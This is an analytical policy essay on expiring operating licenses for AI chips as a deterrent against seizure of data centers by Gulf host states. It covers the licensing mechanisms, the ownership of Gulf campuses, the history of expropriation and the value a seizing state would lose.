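# Time-limited operating licenses as protection against the seizure of AI chips abroad

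## How an expiring license works and why it might protect chips abroad

A time-limited operating license is a signed digital message that lets one specific AI chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new one from the licensor, who holds the signing keys and decides on renewal. The licensor might be a government, the chip's manufacturer or a group acting together. Policy researchers proposed the idea in 2024, mainly as a remedy for smuggling, but it may also help protect chips against seizure. If a government seized a data center on its own territory, or an invading army captured one, the chips' licenses would soon expire, and only someone abroad could renew them.

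### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a specialized chip that does the computation for training and running AI models. The best known are the data center GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Chips of this class made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Supply depends on very few companies: Nvidia for design, TSMC of Taiwan for manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Unlike an algorithm or a dataset, which anyone with a copy can share for free, an accelerator is in one place at a time, and someone can lock it up or take it away.

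Accelerators are worth more in a cluster than scattered, because training a leading model takes thousands of them at once, constantly exchanging intermediate results. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, explains that developers build large clusters because every chip can reach the others over very fast links, maintenance staff can work in one location, and shared memory makes training less vulnerable to hardware faults. Links inside a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the 100 megabits of an ordinary internet connection. In Rahman's model, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much over such ordinary connections as in a single cluster. Scattered chips therefore keep much of their value, but a finished cluster is worth more. Leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s,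 according to O'Gara and colleagues, and the largest sites under construction at the time of their report were to cost billions of dollars. A state that seized such a site would get the chips already wired together, with power and cooling in place.

### Export licenses and operating licenses

The word "license" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An export license is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants these licenses. In January 2026 the bureau moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable accelerators to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants must now certify, among other things, that their exports will not materially delay American orders. Once a chip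 has arrived, the government can punish the exporter or refuse the next shipment, but the export license gives it no technical means of controlling the chip. No widely deployed technical measure stopped an unauthorized party from using a chip after export, according to the Center for a New American Security's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024).

An operating license is a file that the chip reads. The most similar commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of Intel's processors. Much of the literature calls the approach "offline licensing", which can mislead because the owner still has to obtain renewals from outside. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the chip can verify its license without a network connection, and that the owner can fetch renewals whenever a connection or a courier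 is available.

### One license cycle

The mechanism rests on a digital signature. The licensor keeps a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign licenses. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one, so a person who copies the public key out of the chip is no closer to forging a license. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, built a full cycle on this basis:

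1. The owner reads out the chip's device ID, a unique number that is very hard to alter, and sends it to the licensor, along with whatever else the licensor demands (the owner's identity, the purpose, the location).
2. The licensor decides whether to approve. If it does, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a license number and an allowance, and signs the file with its private key.
3. The file travels back to the owner, who loads it into the chip's memory.
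4. On starting up, the chip first confirms that its own firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) is genuine. It then checks that the license carries a valid signature and the right device ID, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible quantity.
5. The chip records the license number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. From then on it works normally while the meter counts down.
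6. At zero the chip halts and looks for another valid license. If it finds none it reports an error and computes nothing until one arrives.

This last moment is when the license lapses. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. Data center GPUs run at roughly 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second, so the sample license would last six to eight days if the chip ran continuously.

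O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a license could meter, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them, they follow usage time closely, and a chip with several clocks can compare their readings to detect tampering. Because the license counts cycles, it has no calendar expiry date. A seized chip that is switched off in a warehouse uses no cycles, but in this design switching it off forfeits whatever remains of the current license.

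Petrie also describes a variant for chips that lack secure memory for a record of old licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner forwards to the licensor to be signed and returned. Because the random data differ every time, a previously signed response won't match a new request.

### Why the design relies on silence

A command to switch off the chips would fail if a government seized the data center, because that government would control the cables and could shield the building against radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends a dead man's switch, a device that stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected or in an unknown place. The licensor only has to stop sending renewals, and a captor who cuts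 the cables also cuts off one route by which renewals could arrive.

Expiring licenses can interrupt service for ordinary customers because a chip cannot distinguish a broken cable or a fault at the licensor's office from a refusal to renew. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to repair the connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices in reserve. The licensor would also need encrypted backups of its keys in several places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. The time allowed for repairs also helps a state that seizes the chips, since it can run them until the current license expires.

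Critics tend to call any such arrangement a kill switch. The December 2024 working paper from CNAS partly rejects that description, saying that offline licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will and that it does not advocate one. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the license, because a licensor cannot interrupt a chip halfway through its allowance. If licenses last a month, an owner who is refused renewal has up to a month to negotiate or move the work elsewhere. If they last half a day, there is little practical difference from a kill switch.

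### Petrie's firmware lock and its successor in silicon

The 2024 design consists entirely of firmware, and its advantage is that it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers might then deliver it as an update even to chips they had already sold. For this to work, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, prevent a return to older firmware without the lock, and have some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets all three requirements.

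It is less clear how much of that memory is free. Each used license leaves a permanent mark in it, and Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or perhaps hundreds of spare bits. If each license took one bit, a hundred bits would allow one license about every 18 days over a five-year working life. This limit gives the licensor a reason to issue long licenses. The firmware design also lets an owner load several licenses ahead of time to avoid interruptions, so a state that seized the chips might find unused licenses with them. Petrie proposes that the licensor require proof that a chip has used up its old licenses before issuing more.

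The 2025 design places thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block generates its own nonce (a random number used once), receives a license valid only for that nonce, and keeps its own count. The count starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid license and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block shuts off the piece of essential logic it controls, perhaps an adder or a switch that routes data across the chip. Since a processor with faulty parts gives faulty results, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

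The circuitry takes up little of the chip. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or somewhat under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Licenses can also expire much sooner, because a block that generates a new random number each time needs no record of old ones. In one of the paper's calculations, each block gets two licenses a day. The new random numbers also leave an owner few licenses to stockpile.

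The silicon version would take years to deploy, because no update can add security blocks to a finished chip, and new accelerators take years to design and longer to displace old ones. Each renewal would also send around 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip, which might worry the operator of a data center deliberately cut off from outside networks. A flaw in the blocks could also stop a paying customer's work. The two locks are meant for different opponents, too. The firmware lock is meant to make evasion unreliable or very expensive, and Petrie concedes that physical attacks could break it. The silicon lock is aimed chiefly at a covert private project with a budget of about $1 billion. Its "ambitious" case is a state openly trying to unlock chips in its possession, as a state that had seized them would be. Whether the lock would hold in that case is a separate question.

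### Where the idea comes from

Two publications in January 2024 started the discussion. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "operating licenses" for data center AI chips. A dedicated security module would make each chip's functioning depend on a license key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licenses would be used against owners who had acquired chips in breach of an export agreement, or users who refused legally required verification. The proposal would apply to export control in the near term and to international agreements on AI later. Ten days after it appeared, RAND, an American research organization, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. Its abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, also concerns policy objectives related to export control.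 Neither CNAS's summary nor RAND's abstract mentions seizure by a host state (the government of the country where the data center stands).

Later work also considers theft, and Petrie expected that stolen chips "would not function for long". The closest published argument to the one about seizure is a short passage by O'Gara and colleagues. They recommend licenses for chips exported to countries with a heightened risk of theft or of onward shipment to places under export control, to limit what anyone gains from either. They do not specify who the thief might be. The passage could be read to include a government, but that would extend it beyond what they wrote.

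Extending licenses from smuggling to seizure is not trivial, because some differences between a smuggler and a seizing state make protection harder and others make it easier. A smuggler wants to stay hidden. CNAS had already distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and seizure clearly belongs to the last, in which attackers spend heavily and do not mind discovery. Several supporting measures in the licensing proposals, including surprise inspections and tamper-evident packaging, become ineffective in that setting because inspectors can no longer enter the site and the state has no need to hide its tampering. The licensor's own task becomes easier, however. Someone has to discover that a chip has been smuggled before anyone can refuse to renew its license, but when a government takes over a data center, the owner will usually know within hours, and the licensor has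 a list of the device IDs.

### What exists in late 2026

No accelerator on sale in late 2026 appears to carry an operating license. Rahman wrote in May that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and that nobody can retrofit it to chips that lack certain firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty governance mechanisms for feasibility and rated both hardware off-switches and remote disablement "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, with no chip design that anyone could build.

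These verdicts are slightly at odds with Petrie's estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year. They are compatible if the estimate refers to the engineering effort on recent chips such as the H100. More than a year has passed, and the lock may have been held up less by engineering than by the lack of a law requiring it or a customer asking for it.

The Chip Security Act, which negotiators are considering for the annual defense bill, would require exported chips to have a different kind of mechanism, one for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the committee text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The mechanism could be an on-site audit or an exchange of signals that shows roughly where a chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats this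 kind of location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. But as the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund stresses, a chip with location verification would keep working even after someone had moved it. Location verification would also be nearly useless against a seizure, since the chips may never leave the building and everybody already knows where they are.

Tracking requirements have already met resistance, and a mandatory lock would presumably meet more. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

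CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware adequately secure, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the world's chips would have it. Protection against seizure could begin before those further four years have passed, because an owner needs locks only on the chips in the cluster being protected, whereas a scheme against smuggling works poorly while most chips in circulation are unlocked. If firms had begun at the end of 2026, the first clusters with secure hardware could be in place between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2030. Clusters built before then would remain as easy to use after a seizure as they are now, unless they received a firmware update before being seized.

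### The argument in five premises

Nothing in these sources sets out the case for licenses as a protection against seizure from beginning to end. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

Premise 1: A state might take AI chips on its territory, or on territory it has invaded, in order to use them.

Premise 2: Lapse would remove most of the value that the state would otherwise get from the chips.

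Premise 3: The state could not restore the chips to working order at a tolerable cost.

Premise 4: The state would know this beforehand and would be swayed by it.

Premise 5: Host states would accept locked chips in the first place.

Conclusion: Operating licenses would make the seizure of AI chips abroad less likely.

The words "in order to use them" matter in Premise 1 because a government might also seize a data center to gain leverage in negotiations or to punish its owner, and chips that have stopped working can serve those purposes about as well as working ones. Premises 2 and 3 together determine the retained share, which is the part of the chips' remaining useful value that the seizing state still obtains despite the license. Premise 2 concerns what the state obtains while the lock holds, and Premise 3 concerns whether the lock continues to hold once the state's engineers have physical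 access to the chips.

If Premise 4 holds, the lock provides deterrence by denial, which means it discourages seizure by making it yield little rather than by threatening punishment. If Premise 4 were false and the first three true, the state would seize the cluster and gain very little, while the owner would lose everything. A licensor whose main fear is hostile actors obtaining computing power might still think the lock worth having, but the owner probably would not.

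Premise 5 works differently in Taiwan and the Gulf. Taiwan's government would have to accept locked chips, but it is the likely victim of an invasion, and nobody would ask the invader for consent. A Gulf government would have to agree to a lock meant to restrain that same government.

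## What seizure means and how likely it is in the Gulf

Seizure here means that a government takes control of AI chips against the will of their owner or operator. The definition is based on control because a government can decide what a data center computes without owning any of its chips. It includes the operator because state-linked companies in the Gulf own many of the chips that American companies are due to run.

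### Forms of seizure

The most familiar form of seizure is expropriation, in which the government passes a law or decree that makes it the owner of the chips, perhaps with compensation. An operating license works well in this case because the date is public, so the licensor knows at once that it should stop renewing.

A government can also leave ownership unchanged and order the operator to do something, such as run a particular job or hand over passwords. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and even close allies' legal systems do not always match American interests. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, without taking its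 shares. A license protects less well against such orders because the operator's staff might keep requesting renewals as usual, possibly under instructions to keep quiet, and the licensor would have to find out that something had changed.

A gradual takeover has no specific date. A regulator might require local staff in the control room, then a local head of security, then local approval of each large customer. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes a related process called "drift", in which a site slips out of effective American oversight by small steps. In Chavez's example, an operator starts with 100,000 licensed GPUs and adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building, until the site is well beyond what American officials reviewed. Drift need not involve hostile intent, but it shows the licensor's difficulty, which is that no single step is serious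 enough to justify cutting off paying customers.

Finally, a host state may refuse to let chips leave. For example, its customs authority could block a company that is closing its site from shipping the hardware home. The company can still run the chips where they are, so at first it loses only the ability to move them. An operating license would be quite useful here, because if the company left the chips behind, they would stop working once the license expired.

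### What the seizing state might want

A government might have several reasons for taking the chips:

- to use them for training or running its own models
- to deny them to their owner, or to the owner's government
- to hold them as a bargaining chip in some other dispute
- to obtain model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model
- to resell the chips or their parts

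Of the reasons to seize chips, only use and resale depend on the chips working. A locked cluster keeps some value in a negotiation because the licensor could unlock it once it was returned.

A time-limited license on the accelerators does not protect model weights that have been copied to a disk. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) point out in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the weights of an advanced model take billions of dollars of work to produce but fit into a few terabytes, which makes them comparatively easy to steal. The thief would need other accelerators to run the model, but a Gulf state would probably have some.

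### Why smuggling is a different problem

Most of the public argument about Gulf chips has concerned smuggling to China, which officials call diversion. In May 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the danger, saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). Patel and colleagues also quote him as saying that an inspector need only visit the data center and count the server racks. Counting racks is a reasonable check against smuggling, although it reveals little about who is using the chips remotely. Neither counting racks nor verifying the chips' location would protect against a seizure.

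Bombardment differs from seizure because the attacker wants to destroy the chips. An invading army might shell one site and capture another, but in the Gulf the host state is the most likely to seize chips, and Iran is the most likely to bomb them.

### Who owns and runs the Gulf campuses

The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the U.S. and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build. American companies would operate the data centers, and the computing power would be reserved for American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is close to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother,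 according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

A preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep a fifth of them and American companies would get the rest. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, from 2025, estimated that the finished campus could hold as many as 2.5 million chips.

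The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion. Chavez reports that G42 owns and funds it, while OpenAI, Oracle and others are to supply and run the models and cloud services. Microsoft has more control under an older, smaller arrangement. It runs its own cloud inside G42's data centers, and the agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside Emirati courts.

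In Saudi Arabia the main company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Its projects differ in who would run them. Humain and Amazon plan to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone", and Humain has also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's xAI, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon would run the cloud in the AI Zone, but Humain's own sites, which it calls AI factories, would have no American operator. Chavez judges that, of the Gulf projects, these leave the host state the most autonomy.

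Qatar has announced less. In December 2025 its national AI company, Qai, agreed to a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The partners have not disclosed who would own or operate the accelerators, so the definition of seizure cannot yet be applied to a particular cluster in Qatar.

| Project | Who owns the chips | Who operates them |
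|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud in G42 data centers | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft runs the cloud and G42 the building |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42, which reportedly owns the site | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies (planned) |
| Rest of the UAE campus | Mostly American companies (planned) | American companies (planned) |
| Amazon and Humain's AI Zone | Not public | Amazon runs the cloud |
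| Humain's AI factories | Humain | Humain |
| Qatar | Not public | Not public |

Two of these rows are marked "probably" because the companies have published little. Just Security noted in 2025 that G42 might own the whole campus and give American companies an exclusive right to rent their portions. In that case, most of the chips in the Emirates would already belong to a company that the president's brother controls.

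### What the United States asked for in return

In exchange for chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. Washington also asked for checks on who would use the computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that his department would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with operators that the American government had approved.

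In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The statement gave no details of those requirements, and the Middle East Institute (2026) urged the department to publish them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size and Humain had received at least some chips, so there was still little in the Gulf to seize compared with what was planned.

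G42 then offered to let Washington monitor its American chips through a "common operating picture", a system meant to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that the system was meant to let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using the clusters in breach of export rules. Such a system would help a licensor decide whether to renew a license. But on its own it only provides information, and G42 could stop reporting when Washington most needed it.

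In July 2026 Commerce moved the Emirates into the export category of close American allies. Press reports described the change as a general opening, and Just Security called the resulting access "near-unfettered". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected that the change had been overstated, because the recipients still need approval by name. The text of the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) supports the narrower reading. Advanced chips can go without an export license to:

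- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but excluding state-owned corporations and contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Still, Just Security is right that the change weakened US control. Commerce had attached its security conditions to export licenses, so those conditions don't apply to shipments that need no license. General prohibitions on certain uses and users remain. The change did not cover Saudi Arabia, which still needs a license for each approval.

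Under the rule, Emirati ministries can now buy advanced chips directly, which gives them less reason to seize anyone else's. But the exemption also covers transfers within the country between approved recipients. On a plain reading, an American company's chips could pass to an Emirati ministry without an export license, so if the ministry took them by force, the US government would have to object on grounds other than the lack of a license.

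G42's approval ends automatically in April 2027 unless Commerce extends it or the company becomes American. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The deadline is a little like an expiring operating license, but it applies only to deliveries, so the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running.

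### When the state's own company holds the chips

If G42 owns the accelerators at Stargate UAE and Humain owns those in its AI factories, expropriation would change very little, because the two governments already control these companies. Two other acts could still matter to the United States.

A Gulf owner could break the conditions of use, for example by renting computing power to a Chinese company or assigning it to a military project that Washington had ruled out. At a Humain site, there would be no American operator to object, so this would not strictly count as seizure, although American officials might well respond as if it did. The owner could also evict the American operator. For example, G42 could lock Oracle's engineers out of Stargate UAE and run the machines with its own staff. That counts as seizure because it overrides the operator's will, even though the owner agrees to it.

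An operating license could respond to either act, but its purpose would depend on who owns the cluster. It protects an American owner from the state, whereas it holds a state owner to a promise made to a foreign government. A state owner would lose a very expensive purchase if the licensor refused renewal, so a state-linked buyer will examine the terms more suspiciously than Microsoft would. If American investors did acquire most of G42, the situation would partly reverse, and an Emirati takeover would again be expropriation in the ordinary sense.

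### The Iranian strikes of 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes and had no interest in using the data centers. Brookings reports that the attacks caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

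In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's regional cloud services were still disrupted in September.

Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Emirati authorities were quietly revising their plans for the Abu Dhabi campus. The first gigawatt would go ahead on its original site with more protection against air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, with interceptors and jamming equipment. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

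No license protects chips from this threat, because a missile can destroy them whether or not they are locked. The war also makes it harder to choose how long a license should last. Repairs after an attack like the one in March may take much longer than the few days that Petrie suggested, but a longer license would let a state that seized the chips use them for longer.

The redesign may also affect the risk of seizure. A dispersed network would be harder for an outside force to capture, but the host state could still reach every site. If the government put its military computing in the same fortified sites as commercial chips, it would also have a good reason to restrict foreign staff and inspectors. A gradual takeover could begin this way without anyone planning it.

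### The case for worry

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known warning. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He argues that the largest clusters should therefore be in the United States or closely allied democracies. He warns that a Gulf government hosting them might physically seize them once the race became close, to build and run such systems itself, or might gain leverage just because others feared it would.

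The argument depends heavily on how much the chips are worth. A Gulf government would wreck its alliance with the United States only for something worth more than the alliance. An ordinary cloud data center is not worth that much, but a cluster that could produce a decisive advantage might be. Just Security's 2025 article similarly suggested that Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it.

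Brookings argues that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on data centers abroad, the host states would gain leverage over American decisions without having to seize anything. They could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. Chavez adds that without clear agreements, a state's sovereignty over buildings on its own soil may ultimately override whatever influence the United States meant to keep.

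### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the general version of this worry in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host state offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, the ore is known to be there, and local staff have learned how to run the site. The host can then demand better terms than it first accepted.

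Data centers fit the pattern only in part. The buildings, power plants and cables are as immovable as a mine. The accelerators can be moved if the host allows it, and they age so quickly that a host with ambitions in AI must soon return to the supplier for more. Each new generation of chips lets the supplier renegotiate on favorable terms. Unusually, the host's own company has put up the capital for the Stargate UAE site, which would be worth little without American chips. TNW's account of G42 giving up Huawei equipment, accepting monitoring and then discussing a sale of majority control suggests that the host has made most of the concessions so far.

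An operating license would add to this effect by letting the supplier keep some of its bargaining power after delivery, when Vernon's theory predicts that it will fade.

### How often states have expropriated

Expropriation was once fairly common. Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of forced divestment in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. Those firms were roughly 5% of the foreign-owned firms in those countries, or about 0.3% a year. He later found that the number of acts peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell steeply. A 1994 follow-up by Michael Minor found that expropriation had almost stopped by the late 1980s. In 2012, Christopher Hajzler found that it had returned on a smaller scale since the 1990s, with many of the cases in mining and oil.

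Kobrin thought expropriations declined partly because governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, and so had less need to own them. If he was right, the decline overstates how much safer foreign property became, because governments still put some of the same pressure on companies through regulation.

The Gulf's own history also points toward slow, negotiated change. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its main oil concessions and kept the foreign companies as partners because it wanted their expertise.

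These numbers are a weak guide to AI clusters. Unlike nearly all the firms in the counts, an AI cluster depends on a single foreign supplier for new equipment every few years, which makes seizing it less attractive. But a government might be more tempted to seize a cluster if it thought the chips were decisive for military power, and none of those firms owned anything like that.

### How likely seizure is now

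The Gulf states would put a great deal at risk by seizing chips. Nvidia and the other American suppliers could withhold the next generation of chips, and China could not have replaced them in 2025. Just Security noted that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. American forces are stationed in the Emirates, and the war with Iran has made their protection more valuable, though it has also left Emirati leaders frustrated with Washington. The Commerce Department puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That includes most of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and American courts and officials could act against all of it.

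Both countries are also still seeking foreign partners. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and international investors for its data centers, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf Data Center Projects Move Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026, in Arabic). A seizure would probably end that effort. The data centers might also lose the engineers who run them, since foreign staff can leave and the Emirates educated only about 15% of their AI workforce, according to an estimate cited by Just Security.

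Outright expropriation of an American company's chips in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia looks very unlikely in the next few years, probably well below 1% a year. Government orders to operators, gradual increases in local control, and breaches of use conditions at state-owned sites are more plausible. A licensor would also find it hardest to know when to stop renewing licenses in these cases.

The estimated likelihood of seizure should rise if the Gulf states stop expecting more American chips, since the argument that seizure is unlikely rests mostly on the future deliveries they would lose. G42's approval expires in April 2027, and Just Security judged that the July rule might also be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. If Washington cut off supply after several hundred thousand accelerators had arrived, the host country would have much less to lose by taking full control of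 them.

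## How much value expiry would take from a seizing state

A state that seized several hundred thousand accelerators would lose part of their value even if the chips needed no license to operate. The manufacturer would stop supplying parts and support, many of the engineers would leave, and no newer chips would arrive. A fair estimate of the effect of license expiry should count only the value lost beyond this.

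### What a seizing state loses anyway

Accelerators wear out more slowly than the most quoted figure, about 9% a year, suggests. That figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. But Zeoli points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) that Meta was counting interruptions, and most GPU memory errors clear after a restart. Zeoli also gives replacement rates from Delta, an American research cluster, of 0.36% a year for the A100, the generation before the H100, and 0.82% for the H100. Delta's staff replaced only six cards in total, two of them H100s, so the H100 rate is very rough. If it held, a state with no replacements would lose about 3% of its H100s in four years.

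Whole servers fail more often than single cards. On IBM's Vela cluster, about 2% of servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). A leading cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, which in most cases only the vendor could fix. If a seizing state could repair none of its crashed servers, a loss of 2% a month would shrink the fleet by a fifth in one year and by three-fifths in four. That is close to a worst case, because some repairs are simple, such as the faulty memory modules that IBM's own staff replaced. A state can also strip broken servers for parts, as Russian airlines have done with Western aircraft they kept after 2022.

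Chinese firms repair embargoed AI chips without the manufacturer's help. Nvidia cannot legally service restricted chips in China, but about a dozen small firms there do, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One of them repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each, and has a test room that holds 256 servers. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." By then, however, some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years.

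Whether such workshops could support a seized fleet depends on which failure rate is right. At Delta's rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 820 repairs a year, which that one firm could handle in two months. But people in the Chinese repair trade say a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20,000 to 50,000 repairs a year, well beyond the firm's capacity.

Nvidia could also withhold driver and security updates. The chips would keep running on the software already installed, but they would slowly lose value as new AI models came to need newer software and known security flaws went unfixed. The flaws would matter less if the state kept the cluster off outside networks. Even without a seizure, Nvidia eventually drops old chips from its new software. Its CUDA programming platform stopped supporting the Volta generation in August 2025, after eight years.

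Skilled operators are harder to replace, at least for the largest jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) estimates from Meta's experience that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Under the usual method, any failure forces every GPU to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Each recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster does useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's engineers raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups and restarting only the group with the fault. A state whose engineers knew only the usual method would get a little over half as much useful work from the same hardware.

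The penalty is small for smaller jobs. Meta's training runs on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of their time on useful work. A state could therefore split a large site into several clusters and lose very little, unless it wanted to train one very large model.

A large cluster also needs spare machines to take over from broken ones. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures on the Delta supercomputer, projects that operators of larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity, and IBM keeps about 10% of the servers in its Vela cluster in reserve. A seizing state with no new deliveries would have to set aside some of the seized machines as spares.

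The state would probably not get the owner's AI models either. An operator can keep model weights encrypted on disk and hold the keys abroad, so the state could not read them. But it could download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and argues that demand for such models keeps older GPUs useful. Encryption would therefore deny the state the best models, but the state could still use the chips for plenty of other work.

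The seizing state's largest loss is probably access to the next generation of chips. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts Nvidia's GB200 at four to five times the speed of the H100 for inference (running a model after training). A state that missed an improvement of that size would fall behind quickly. Losing that access makes seizure less attractive, but it does not reduce what the seized chips can do, and it might even raise their value to the state, which could no longer buy better ones.

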